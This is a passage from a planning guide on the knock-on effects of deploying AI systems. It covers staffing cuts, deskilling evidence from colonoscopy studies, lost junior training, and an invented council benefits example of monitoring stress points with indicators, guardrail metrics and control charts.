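The risk of cutting too many staff is easier to establish. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that more than 80% of organisations surveyed expected to reduce the number of customer service agents within 18 months. Those that base the reduction on how many contacts the AI takes over, rather than how many minutes of work it saves, will probably cut too many.

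A team can test for this before the AI exists. It should apply the planned handoff rule to last year's records to find the cases the AI would leave to staff, then add up the time staff spent on them. Next, it can run a four-week trial in which a randomly chosen group of agents takes only cases of that kind while their colleagues take the usual mixture. If the first group needs 15 minutes for contacts that used to take 13, or takes more sick days, the staffing plan should allow for that. The team should also count customers who call back, because overloaded agents may end calls sooner, much as busy code reviewers approved more changes without comment.

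### Whether people lose skills they stop using

The most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

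The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With the AI's help they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the original rate, though that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

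The study's main comparison is between two periods, so it is not a randomised experiment, even though the date decided who got AI. AI was also not the only change between the periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed appointments for other patients on their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many diagnostic examinations as before, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

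*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections, including that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking and that the fall in adenomas per examination was not statistically significant. The second objection seems weak, because the number fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change, which is more reassuring.

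These doctors also probably hadn't lost a skill through lack of practice, because they had nearly 28 years' experience on average and were still doing almost half of their diagnostic examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If that is right, the doctors needed to pay more attention, and extra practice might not have helped.

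In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
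| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement mostly reflects which of them did the later examinations. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish decline may have been temporary.

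*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) makes that explanation less convincing. One Japanese centre had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. However, doctors in both Japan and Norway gained experience during the studies, which could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian study may also have been too small to detect one. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25% requires about 1,250 examinations in each period, and the experienced doctors did about 1,050.

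*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. A planner should test for skill loss rather than assume it will happen.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines an effect to test for. The *skilling effect* is how well people decide without AI after a period of using it, minus how well they would have decided without AI if they had never used it. Measuring it requires a control group.

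For example, a benefits office could give an AI system to 20 of its 40 caseworkers, chosen at random, for three months. All 40 would then decide the same 50 old cases without help. If those who had used the AI got 78% right and the others got 84% right, the skilling effect would be −6 percentage points. The office could repeat the test a month after withdrawing the AI to see whether the difference lasts. Ideally, it would mix the old cases into ordinary work without identifying them, because people concentrate harder in an exam and a formal test could miss a loss of attention.

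### How beginners learn when AI does the simple tasks

Some people never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term *never-skilling* for cases where AI does the mental work that would have developed a person's ability. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this to the whole economy. They treat expertise as a stock that people build up by doing routine work. If AI does that work, fewer people will later be able to check its output, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Their argument is theoretical, and they also expect that practice in AI simulations could help people master a skill faster.

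Employers may hire fewer beginners, or beginners may get jobs but learn less in them. The best-known evidence on hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP covering at least 3.5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

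The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was largest in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use it as an aid.

Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology firms and a general reluctance to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these points by showing that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms. Education is a bigger problem for their case. In one comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points once they allowed for the share of workers with degrees. Something else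 could be hurting graduate jobs, or AI could be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case education is part of how AI has its effect.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also disputes the timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the trends differed earlier, especially during the pandemic, but say exposed occupations had returned to roughly their old position by November 2022. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

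*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews studies for and against the claim that AI reduces junior employment. One found that firms that adopted AI reduced junior employment relative to senior employment, mainly by hiring fewer juniors. Others argue that any general slowdown in hiring would shrink the youngest group, because people leave it when they turn 26 and only new hires can replace them. The number of young workers can therefore fall even if no employer has decided to do without them.

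In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US government survey to look for an effect on unemployment in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

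This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is employed and isn't learning to program. A team concerned about the future supply of senior programmers should therefore look at how many beginners enter the occupation. Advertised junior posts can also be misleading. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) includes figures from the job site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026.

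Evidence on how much beginners learn with AI is thin and mixed. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood the code less well and were worse at debugging, especially if they used the help passively, and they didn't save a significant amount of time. In the puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, found more polyps with AI and were no worse afterwards. They still did every examination themselves, which may matter more than whether they had AI.

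Before launch, a team can list the tasks that beginners learn from and count how many each beginner would still do if the system succeeded. In the planning example, suppose a trainee at an architect's practice draws 30 house extensions before working on larger buildings. If residents use the council's free tool for every extension, that number falls to zero. The practice should ask its senior staff what they learned from drawing extensions. Exercises could probably teach trainees the planning rules, but not how to tell a client that the kitchen they want won't fit.

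The practice could then test a replacement by having half of its new trainees follow the new programme for six months while the rest still drew extensions. Both groups would then design the same small building without help. A practice with only two or three trainees would learn little from its own results, so several such practices would have to run the trial together. Six months is long enough to show whether trainees can measure a house, but not who will become a good architect.

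### Why a shortage of trained people is easy to miss

Suppose a firm has 60 senior staff, three of whom retire each year. It hires five trainees a year, and three of them become senior six years later. AI then takes over the trainees' work, and the firm stops hiring trainees. For six years it still has 60 seniors, because people already in training keep qualifying. In the seventh year the number drops to 57. If the firm notices at once and hires trainees again the following year, the number still falls to 39 before any of them qualify.

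During those first six years, the firm saves the trainees' salaries and has no obvious problem. A call centre with too few staff has a queue within days, and its agents will complain. A drop in a doctor's detection rate can be measured against the earlier rate, which is why *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling the most visible way in which AI harms learning. A person who never learned the skill has no earlier rate, and people the firm never hired can't complain to it.

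A firm may also expect to recruit senior staff from its competitors. That works for one firm, but not if all of them stop training. The firm's managers may therefore honestly foresee no shortage even if one is coming, so the team should also ask the professional body or the colleges.

### Which skills to keep

Some skills, such as adding long columns of figures by hand, aren't worth keeping. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on a large randomised study of American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they didn't. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, compares the AI to a car's reversing camera. Drivers may come to depend on the camera and have more accidents without it, but it may also prevent accidents.

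Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often the AI is available. Let B be the success rate before AI, W the rate with AI, and U the rate without AI among people who have got used to it. If AI is available for a share a of cases, the average result improves when

a > (B − U)/(W − U)

provided that W is greater than U. If B is 30%, W is 36% and U is 24%, AI only has to be available more than half the time. At 99% availability, the average is nearly 36%, and the loss of unaided skill hardly matters. But if the Polish figures reflect the effect of AI, no level of availability would be enough, because doctors with AI (25.3%) found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived (28.4%). The team therefore needs to measure all three rates, and the American study did not report U.

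An average can also hide a disaster. If the AI fails everywhere for a day, all the cases that depend on it suffer at once. And if nobody can do the task without the AI, people may not notice when it is wrong. In comments on the Polish study, published by the Science Media Centre, one expert says people might not care about lost skill if doctors find more cancer, but a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if left unsupervised.

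A skill is worth keeping if people need it for urgent work while the AI is unavailable, if they need it to check the AI, or if they can't learn a more important skill without it.

| Task the AI takes over | Can it wait during a failure? | Does other work depend on the skill? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a customer's tariff | Usually, for a few hours | Hardly | Let the skill go and keep a written guide |
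| Drawing a simple house extension | Yes, for days | Yes, trainees learn the planning rules from it | Keep it in training |
| Finding adenomas | Not once the examination has begun | Yes, a doctor must notice what the AI misses | Keep it for every doctor who does colonoscopies |

The answers may change as AI improves. A firm that expects to need only 20 seniors in ten years would waste money by training replacements for all 60. It could hire two trainees a year instead of five, as a fairly cheap precaution in case the expectation is wrong. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that people who serve as a backup get less practice at handling a system's failures as the system becomes more reliable.

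Staff who must keep a skill therefore need regular time to work without the AI, and the staffing plan must include those hours. If 20 caseworkers each spend one day a month on unaided cases, the office needs roughly one extra full-time person. The office should also repeat the unaided test periodically, because the Polish doctors worked without AI almost half the time and their detection rate still fell.

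## Choosing which stress points to monitor and by which indicators

A map can easily show a dozen stress points, but few teams can monitor more than three or four well. Which ones to monitor depends on how far the extra load exceeds the spare capacity at each point, and on how an overload would affect people.

In this invented example, a city council uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Decisions used to take three weeks, close to the British average of 21 days for new claims in DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 8/2026 lite* (2026), a government bulletin for councils. The headline metric is the average time from claim to decision. The success assumption is that the system decides every claim correctly within a day. Because claiming is now easy, the council expects claims to rise from 100 to 130 a week. Many of the extra claimants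 aren't sure they qualify, so approvals rise only from 80 to 90, while refusals double from 20 to 40.

People can appeal against a refusal within a month. The appeals panel sometimes overturns a correct decision, because claimants bring evidence they didn't have before. Local advice charities help claimants prepare their appeals, and also help tenants who have fallen behind with the rent. The council pays the benefit from a yearly budget.

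### Comparing extra load with headroom

A quarter of refused claimants appeal, and each appeal takes the panel six hours. Appeals will therefore rise from 5 a week to 10, adding 30 hours of work. The panel has 50 hours a week and already uses 30, so its headroom is 20 hours. The ratio of extra load to headroom is 30/20 = 1.5. Any ratio above 1 means the backlog will grow, in this case by 10 hours of work each week. Even a ratio slightly below 1 means long waits.

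The ratio works in any unit, as long as load and headroom are measured in the same one. Ten extra awards a week make 520 in a year. If each runs until the end of the year, they last 26.5 weeks on average, and at £75 a week they cost about £1.03 million. The budget has £1.3 million to spare, so the ratio is 0.8.

| Stress point | Extra load | Headroom | Ratio | Likely harm from overload | Can anyone undo it? | Time to add capacity |
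|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charities' general advice | 20 hours a week | 5 hours | 4.0 | People miss the deadline to appeal | Sometimes | Six months |
| Appeals panel | 30 hours a week | 20 hours | 1.5 | People wait months for money | Mostly, by paying arrears | Six months |
| Payments budget | £1.03 million a year | £1.3 million | 0.8 | Cuts to other services | Mostly | One month |
| Charities' eviction adviser | 8 hours a week | 10 hours | 0.8 | A tenant loses a home | Rarely | A year |

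The last column matters because strain can build up before help is available. If the council starts looking for new panel members on launch day, they will be ready after 26 weeks. By then the backlog will be 260 hours, or more than five weeks' work, so the council should start recruiting before launch. The charities have even less time, because they will be 15 hours short from the first week. At two hours per person, they will turn away seven or eight people a week. The council can top up its budget within a month, long before the reserve runs out.

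The team should write these estimates as ranges. If there could be 2 to 8 extra appeals a week, the panel's ratio lies between 0.6 and 2.4. A team that sees this range will probably spend an afternoon finding out why people appeal, which would be more useful than arguing about whether the panel ranks second or third.

The systems in these rows also affect each other. If an overloaded charity turns people away, fewer people may appeal, and the panel could then seem to be coping.

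### How scoring scales mislead

Instead of estimating hours and pounds, many teams would rate each stress point from 1 to 5 on several scales and multiply the ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with such methods. The basic one is that the ratings only give an order. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying ratings produces a number with no clear meaning.

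The method can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In an example Krisper takes from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate both spills as frequent, but the small one as negligible and the large one as more serious, so the large one gets higher priority. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one.

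Scales also give very different cases the same score. If 5 means "more than twice the headroom", ratios of 2.1 and 21 both score 5. The problem is worst when high scores on one scale go with low scores on the other, which happens often because common strains tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Ranking by the product of the scores can then be worse than ranking at random.

Krisper recommends abandoning risk matrices altogether and simulating the full range of possible losses, though Krisper's research group was developing a tool for doing this. Simulation is too much for a team whose data come from four telephone calls, but such a team can avoid most of these errors with little effort by keeping real units wherever they exist.

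Some harms have no common unit. Suppose the council rates overload, number of people affected and severity, then multiplies the three ratings. The printing contractor, which would have to send far more letters, gets 5, 5 and 1, for a product of 25. The eviction adviser gets 2, 1 and 5, for a product of 10. The council would then rank letters arriving a day late above families losing their homes.

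Car makers had the same problem. Their traditional method multiplied ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Quality Digest (2020) compares two faults that both score 240. One is a minor annoyance that inspectors almost never catch (3 × 8 × 10), and the other can kill the customer, though inspectors catch most cases (10 × 8 × 3). The method needed an extra rule that any fault with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention regardless of its total. In 2019 the American and German industry associations replaced the multiplication with a table that gives most weight to severity.

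The council can adopt the special rule directly. A stress point goes on the list, whatever its total, if an overload could make someone lose their home, health or freedom and nobody could put that right afterwards. The rest follow in order of their ratios. This puts the eviction adviser first, although the adviser's ratio is below 1.

The rule can't distinguish between strains if people describe every one as catastrophic. The team should have to explain step by step how the overload would cause the harm. It should also leave out harms that can't happen. The 2019 table similarly gives even a lethal fault low priority if it is physically impossible.

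An overload that is easy to detect is no less harmful, but it needs less new monitoring. The finance department would notice an overspent budget anyway, whereas nobody at the council would hear that a charity had turned someone away. The budget therefore needs only one figure, from an existing report.

The council drops the printing contractor from its list of stress points to monitor. NIST's *Measure*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, advises organisations to start with the most significant risks and to record which ones they won't measure and why. If the letters later turn out to matter, the council can use that record to check whether its reasoning was bad or circumstances changed.

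### A chain of four indicators

Few ready-made indicators exist for stress points like these. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, and many had little connection to where people experience harm. The search ended in early 2024, so newer measures may be better, but a team will probably have to write its own.

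A useful set follows the strain from the work that arrives to the people it affects. For the appeals panel, the chain would be:

- **Load:** hours of work in the appeals that arrive each week.
- **Headroom:** panel hours left after that work.
- **Quality of handling:** the share of decisions that deal with the claimant's main evidence.
- **Outcome:** the share of successful appellants who waited more than eight weeks for their money.

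Load changes first, but it is hard to interpret without knowing capacity. A panel with 90 hours available can handle 60 hours of appeals. Headroom measures this spare capacity, but staff can preserve it by rushing cases. Checking the quality of their work shows whether they are rushing, but only for cases that reached the panel. Outcomes matter most, but they appear late and have other causes. For example, evictions might rise because of higher rents.

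Suppose six months after launch the panel receives ten appeals a week, as expected, and has no backlog. The clerk explains that each appeal now takes five hours instead of six, so the panel can just fit all ten into its 50 hours. A monthly check of 20 decisions finds that the share that address the main evidence has fallen from 90% to 70%. Without that check, the council would conclude its forecast had been too pessimistic.

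This is also why the team should calculate load at the pre-launch pace of six hours per appeal. If it used the current pace, rushing would make the load appear to shrink.

Monitoring quality requires checking the work itself, because records can mislead. Toulany and Shojania give the example of a clinic that could score very well on smoking counselling because its notes say doctors gave it, even if the advice took ten seconds. Similarly, a ticked box marked "evidence considered" doesn't show whether anyone considered the evidence.

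### The indicator sheet

The council could write down its choices on a sheet like this one.

| Indicator and definition | Denominator | Source | Owner | Frequency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline metric: total days from claim to decision | New claims decided that month | Claims system | Benefits manager | Monthly | One week |
| Charity load: adviser hours that refused claimants ask for, including those turned away | One week | Tally of calls and visits | Charity managers | One week in four | Two days |
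| Charity headroom: adviser hours not yet booked | All adviser hours that week, for general advice and evictions separately | Appointments diary | Charity managers | One week in four | Two days |
| Charity quality: people who get a full appointment before their deadline | Refused claimants who ask for help | Appointments diary and tally | Charity managers | One week in four | Five weeks |
| Charity outcome: refused claimants who become homeless within six months | All claimants refused that month | Council homelessness records | Housing manager | Monthly | Seven months |
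| Panel load: new appeals × six hours | One week | Appeals register | Panel clerk | Weekly | One day |
| Panel headroom: panel hours minus load | All panel hours that week | Rota | Panel clerk | Weekly | One day |
| Panel quality: decisions that deal with the main evidence | 20 decisions chosen at random | Decision letters | Independent reader | Monthly | Two weeks |
| Panel outcome: successful appellants who waited over eight weeks for payment | All appeals allowed that month | Payments system | Payments manager | Monthly | Two weeks |
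| Budget: cost to year end of awards already made | Payments budget for the year | Finance ledger | Finance manager | Monthly | Two weeks |

Ten indicators is already IHI's upper limit, so any addition should replace something. The owner makes sure the figure is produced and correct. The delay is the time between an event and the day someone can read about it. The homelessness figure arrives seven months late, so the council can use it to check whether it was right to worry, but not as a timely warning. Each indicator also needs an alarm level, which the team can set once it has a baseline.

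Definitions and denominators need the most care. In Britain's Housing Benefit statistics, for example, the average decision time is the total number of processing days divided by the number of cases processed, according to the government's methodology note, *Housing Benefit speed of processing statistics*. The average excludes revisions after an appeal and cases that appear to have taken more than 365 days, most of which are software or processing errors.

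Those are reasonable choices for comparing councils, but they would hide strain. If a council refuses a claim in one day and the panel awards the money six months later, the claim counts as taking one day. If 99 claims take a day each and another has been stuck for 200 days, the average is still one day, because it leaves out undecided claims. Beside the average, the council should report the number of undecided claims and the age of the oldest.

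### Balancing measures, guardrail metrics and paired indicators

Managers in several fields have had the same idea of monitoring harm as well as progress towards a target. Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, compared using an indicator to riding a bicycle, because people steer towards what they are looking at. A manager who watches stock levels will cut stocks, perhaps until the factory runs short. Grove recommended pairing indicators, such as stock levels and shortages, to measure "both effect and counter-effect", as quoted in *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove* (2016). The excerpts in *LEADERSHIP LIBRARY* add that a measure of quantity should be paired with a measure of quality.

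Pairing indicators is quick and works well within one office, where the panel's hours pair naturally with the quality of its decisions. But someone who asks only for the opposite of "days to decision" will probably think of wrong decisions and overlook the effects on a charity across town.

Balancing measures in healthcare track effects outside the area being improved. Staff can also use them to win support. One improvement expert interviewed by Toma and colleagues said they could be a "goodwill builder", because colleagues see that someone has taken their worries seriously. But they remain rare. Another interviewee estimated that one safety programme had 49 pages of measures, of which two or three were balancing measures.

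Few studies have tested them on real data either, as Aron, Tseng and colleagues point out in *Counterbalancing measures*. Their own study used records from American veterans' hospitals for 2013 and 2016 to examine whether efforts to stop doctors treating diabetes too aggressively had led them to treat other patients too little. This is a good model for the council because the feared harm is specific enough to look for.

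Online companies have the strictest version. They release a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how the streaming service Spotify does it. A change meant to increase music listening might have minutes of music as its success metric and minutes of podcasts as a *guardrail metric*, which must not fall by more than a set amount. That amount is the *non-inferiority margin*. If δ is the true change in podcast minutes, the company starts from the assumption that

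δ ≤ −margin

and releases the change only if the data are strong enough to reject this. Suppose the margin is 2% and the experiment estimates a fall of 0.5%. If the plausible range runs from a fall of 1.4% to a rise of 0.4%, the change passes. If a smaller experiment gives a range from a fall of 2.6% to a rise of 1.6%, it fails, although the estimate is the same.

An ordinary test for harm would flag neither result, because both ranges include zero. A guardrail instead puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, so a small pilot that found no significant harm isn't enough. Spotify uses both kinds of test and decides in advance which combination of results will lead to a release.

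Each added guardrail makes a harmless change less likely to be approved, because the change has to pass them all. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it will pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more statistical power, which usually means recruiting more users.

The council could borrow the advance commitment and the burden of proof, but the comparison between users would often fail. If it gave the AI system to a random half of claimants, both halves would wait in the same queue at the same charities, so the two groups would show no difference even if the queue doubled. The council would have to compare districts with separate charities, and it may not have enough such districts.

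Some companies instead combine everything into one score. For a council, this would bring back the problem with the multiplied ratings, because enough fast decisions could offset a few evictions in the score.

### Turning a concern into something observable

People rarely express their worries as indicators. A teacher may say, for example, that colleagues "rely on the chatbot too much". The CIRCLE framework of Schwartz and colleagues describes how to turn such a remark into a number.

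Evaluators first ask people in the setting what worries them, then name and define the worry. In a school that uses a chatbot, for example, they define over-reliance as the possibility that teachers and pupils let it make judgements they would otherwise make themselves. They then narrow this to observable behaviour, such as whether teachers still review the material. Next they run trials in realistic conditions and record how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what pupils are supposed to learn. Transcripts, quiz results and the teacher's later actions help them interpret the count. They discuss the findings with the school, then keep monitoring at the pupil, classroom, school and district levels.

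The council could do the same with a charity worker's remark that "people just give up". It might define giving up as dropping a reasonable case because of the effort or the wait. It could count the people who open the online appeal form but don't send it within the month. It would also have to telephone some of them to ask why they stopped, because a clear refusal letter may have convinced them that they had no case.

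The teacher's review rate needs a similar check. A teacher who reviews fewer quizzes because they are always good may be using their time sensibly. A better test might be to slip in a quiz that omits a required topic and see whether the teacher notices.

Nobody has yet shown that CIRCLE works in practice. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined classroom and present no trial data. There is no evidence that two teams starting from the same worry would arrive at similar measures, or that the measures predict what pupils learn. The full procedure is also slow and costly, and its creators accept that many teams couldn't manage it alone. They suggest shared libraries of tested measures, which would help. Meanwhile, a small team can write down the worry, its definition and the behaviour it will count, which takes perhaps an hour and makes weak connections between them easier to spot.

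### How monitoring goes wrong

**Averages can hide an overloaded group.** Suppose 90% of the charities' clients wait 3 days for an appointment, and the 10% who need an interpreter wait 33 days. The average wait is 6 days, which seems acceptable. NIST recommends looking past averages for pockets of failure and breaking results down by group. For small groups, the team should combine several months of data. If only five people a month need an interpreter, one person changes the monthly rate by 20 percentage points.

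**The data belong to somebody else.** A council would need the government's statistics to compare its decision times with other councils'. These arrive about four months late, and councils don't have to supply the data. In August 2026 DWP announced the final release of the series. After a consultation, it also discontinued its *Housing Benefit Debt Recoveries statistics*, which covered overpaid benefit. The council would still have its own records but could no longer compare them with other councils'. For each outside source, a team should agree in writing before launch who will supply what and for how long, and name a second source. A charity is also more likely to agree if the team asks for weekly totals instead of client records.

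**The indicator becomes a target.** If the council praises the panel for keeping its headroom, the clerk may start returning appeals as incomplete so that they don't count as load. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, found some evidence that hospitals game measures tied to targets and sanctions. It is safest not to use monitoring figures for bonuses, rankings or contract renewals. Toulany and Shojania also suggest asking the people a measure covers whether it would punish anyone unfairly and how someone could manipulate it. The clerk will know that appeals can be returned as incomplete, so the council can count those too.

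**Monitoring takes time from the people it should protect.** If advisers fill in a ten-minute form for each of 20 clients a week, the forms take 3 hours 20 minutes. The charities had only five spare hours, so the forms would use up two-thirds of that time before any extra client arrived. The sheet therefore needs only a simple tally in one week out of four. The council should also pay for the time, since its system makes the counting necessary. Monitoring can also benefit those who do it, and *Incentivizing performance in health care* identified better capacity planning as one such benefit. A charity could use the tally to support its next grant application.

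**Complaints can fall because people have given up.** Toulany and Shojania note that a clinic with few complaints may be good, or may have patients who don't feel able to complain or don't know how. They also compare two studies of similar programmes to prevent falls in hospital. The study that relied on staff to report falls found 34% fewer injuries, while the one that combined several sources found no difference. They think the drop in the first study probably reflects a change in reporting.

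The council should look at appeals in the same way. If they drop from 25% of refusals to 15%, the letters may have become clearer, or the charities may have turned people away. Calling 30 refused claimants who didn't appeal would help show which. If ten of them had new evidence but nobody to help them present it, the panel's spare hours would be a sign that people who need help to appeal aren't getting it.

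### When to interview people instead

Numerical indicators are of little use before anyone knows what to count. Toulany and Shojania describe a study of patient safety in which errors of clinical judgement made up 25% of malpractice claims but only 1% of staff incident reports. When executives walked around the wards, they heard about computer systems that didn't work and about broken sinks, which no form would have had a box for.

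Interviews also work better when cases are few and serious. The eviction adviser may see only four people a week, so a percentage would vary widely by chance, but the adviser could describe every case in half an hour. Interviews also help because staff often absorb strain in ways that don't appear in any record. Asking "What have you stopped doing to keep up?" can reveal this. An adviser might answer that they no longer have time to phone landlords and ask them to wait for the rent.

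Interviews can't show how common a problem is, and one upsetting case can dominate a conversation. A charity that gets its funding from the council may play down its difficulties, or exaggerate them if a grant is coming up. It would help if someone from outside the benefits department asked several people the same questions each month. If three advisers mention calls with landlords, the charity can count those calls from its telephone bill, which gives the council a new indicator without another form to fill in.

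## Setting baselines and alarm levels, and finding the cause of a change

If the council's appeals panel receives eight appeals in a week, that may be a sign of strain or just a busy week. To tell which, the council needs a *baseline*, a record of the indicator from before the AI system could have affected it. The baseline shows how much the indicator normally varies, and the council will also need it to find the cause of a change.

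### How long a baseline must be

Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018), in *Sense and sensibility*, give the usual recommendation of 20 to 30 readings for a baseline. Collecting 25 readings takes about six months if they are weekly and over two years if they are monthly. The charities count only one week in four, so they would need nearly two years. The council could pay them to count every week for the six months before launch, then go back to one week in four.

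A much shorter baseline gives unreliable alarm levels. *Retrospective analysis of linear accelerator output constancy checks using process control techniques*, a study of radiotherapy machines, found that alarm levels calculated from four readings varied widely. Even a baseline of 25 groups of four or five measurements underestimates the normal variation about half the time, and by more than a tenth in one case in ten, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open statistics textbook. An underestimate sets the alarm levels too close to the average, which causes extra false alarms.

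The baseline should end before the council announces the system, because people may delay a claim if they hear that claiming will soon be easier. It should also cover at least a full year, because a baseline from April to September would miss winter, when heating bills may leave more tenants behind with the rent. Two or three years are better, because the council can't tell from one year whether a busy January was typical. If appeals in January usually run 30% above the yearly average, the council can divide January's figures by 1.3 before comparing them with other months. A twelve-month rolling average also removes seasonal variation, but three months after a lasting rise, it has moved by only a quarter of the full amount.

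If nobody kept a record, the council may be able to reconstruct one from appointment diaries, telephone bills or the dates on letters. If the system has launched in only some districts, the council can use the others as a late baseline. Staff memories are a last resort, since people tend to remember the worst weeks.

A team can also start from what is acceptable instead of what is normal. The textbook chapter does this with 15 holes drilled in surgical tables. Nobody knew the usual average or variation of their diameters, but each had to measure 0.25, give or take 0.01. The chapter therefore calculates an average and a spread that would comfortably meet this requirement, and tests the holes against them. The council could do the same for the panel, because it knows the panel has 50 hours a week.

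### Control charts

A *control chart* is a graph of an indicator over time, with a line at the baseline average and a limit on each side. The limits usually lie three standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation measures how far readings typically fall from their average. Ordinary variation rarely produces a reading beyond a limit, so when one appears, someone should look for its cause. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in 1924, according to NIST's statistical handbook, *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*.

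For a count of independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. The panel used to get 5 appeals a week, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 5 + 3 × 2.24 = 11.7, so twelve or more appeals in a week would set off an alarm. There is no lower limit because it would be below zero. NIST considers this method adequate for averages of at least 5.

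For other indicators, the team can estimate the standard deviation by taking the average difference between consecutive readings, ignoring minus signs, and dividing it by 1.128. If an adviser's weekly hours are 20, 26, 22 and 19, the differences are 6, 4 and 3. Their average is 4.33, so the standard deviation is about 3.8. A real baseline would have more readings. This method is also safer for counts that arrive in batches, as when a charity sends in a month's appeals together.

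The level may have shifted during the baseline period. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen therefore recommend starting with a *run chart*, a plot of the readings with a line at their median, which can be drawn by hand. Among 24 readings, more than 8 in a row on one side of the line, or fewer than 8 crossings of it, suggest that the level has shifted. The council should then find out why before it calculates any limits. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen tested these rules on simulated data with sudden, lasting shifts, and acknowledge that slow trends, waves and isolated outliers are more common in their own hospital work.

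Once the limits are set, the council should keep them fixed. If it recalculated them every month, a growing queue would gradually come to look normal. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* advises teams to freeze the baseline average and limits and extend them into the future. HFMA's *The SPC advantage*, written for NHS finance staff, suggests resetting them only after a statistically significant change that has lasted, perhaps for 12 readings, and ideally has a known cause. Because a queue can be steady at three times its old length, the council should keep the original line on the chart even after a reset.

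### False alarms and slow alarms

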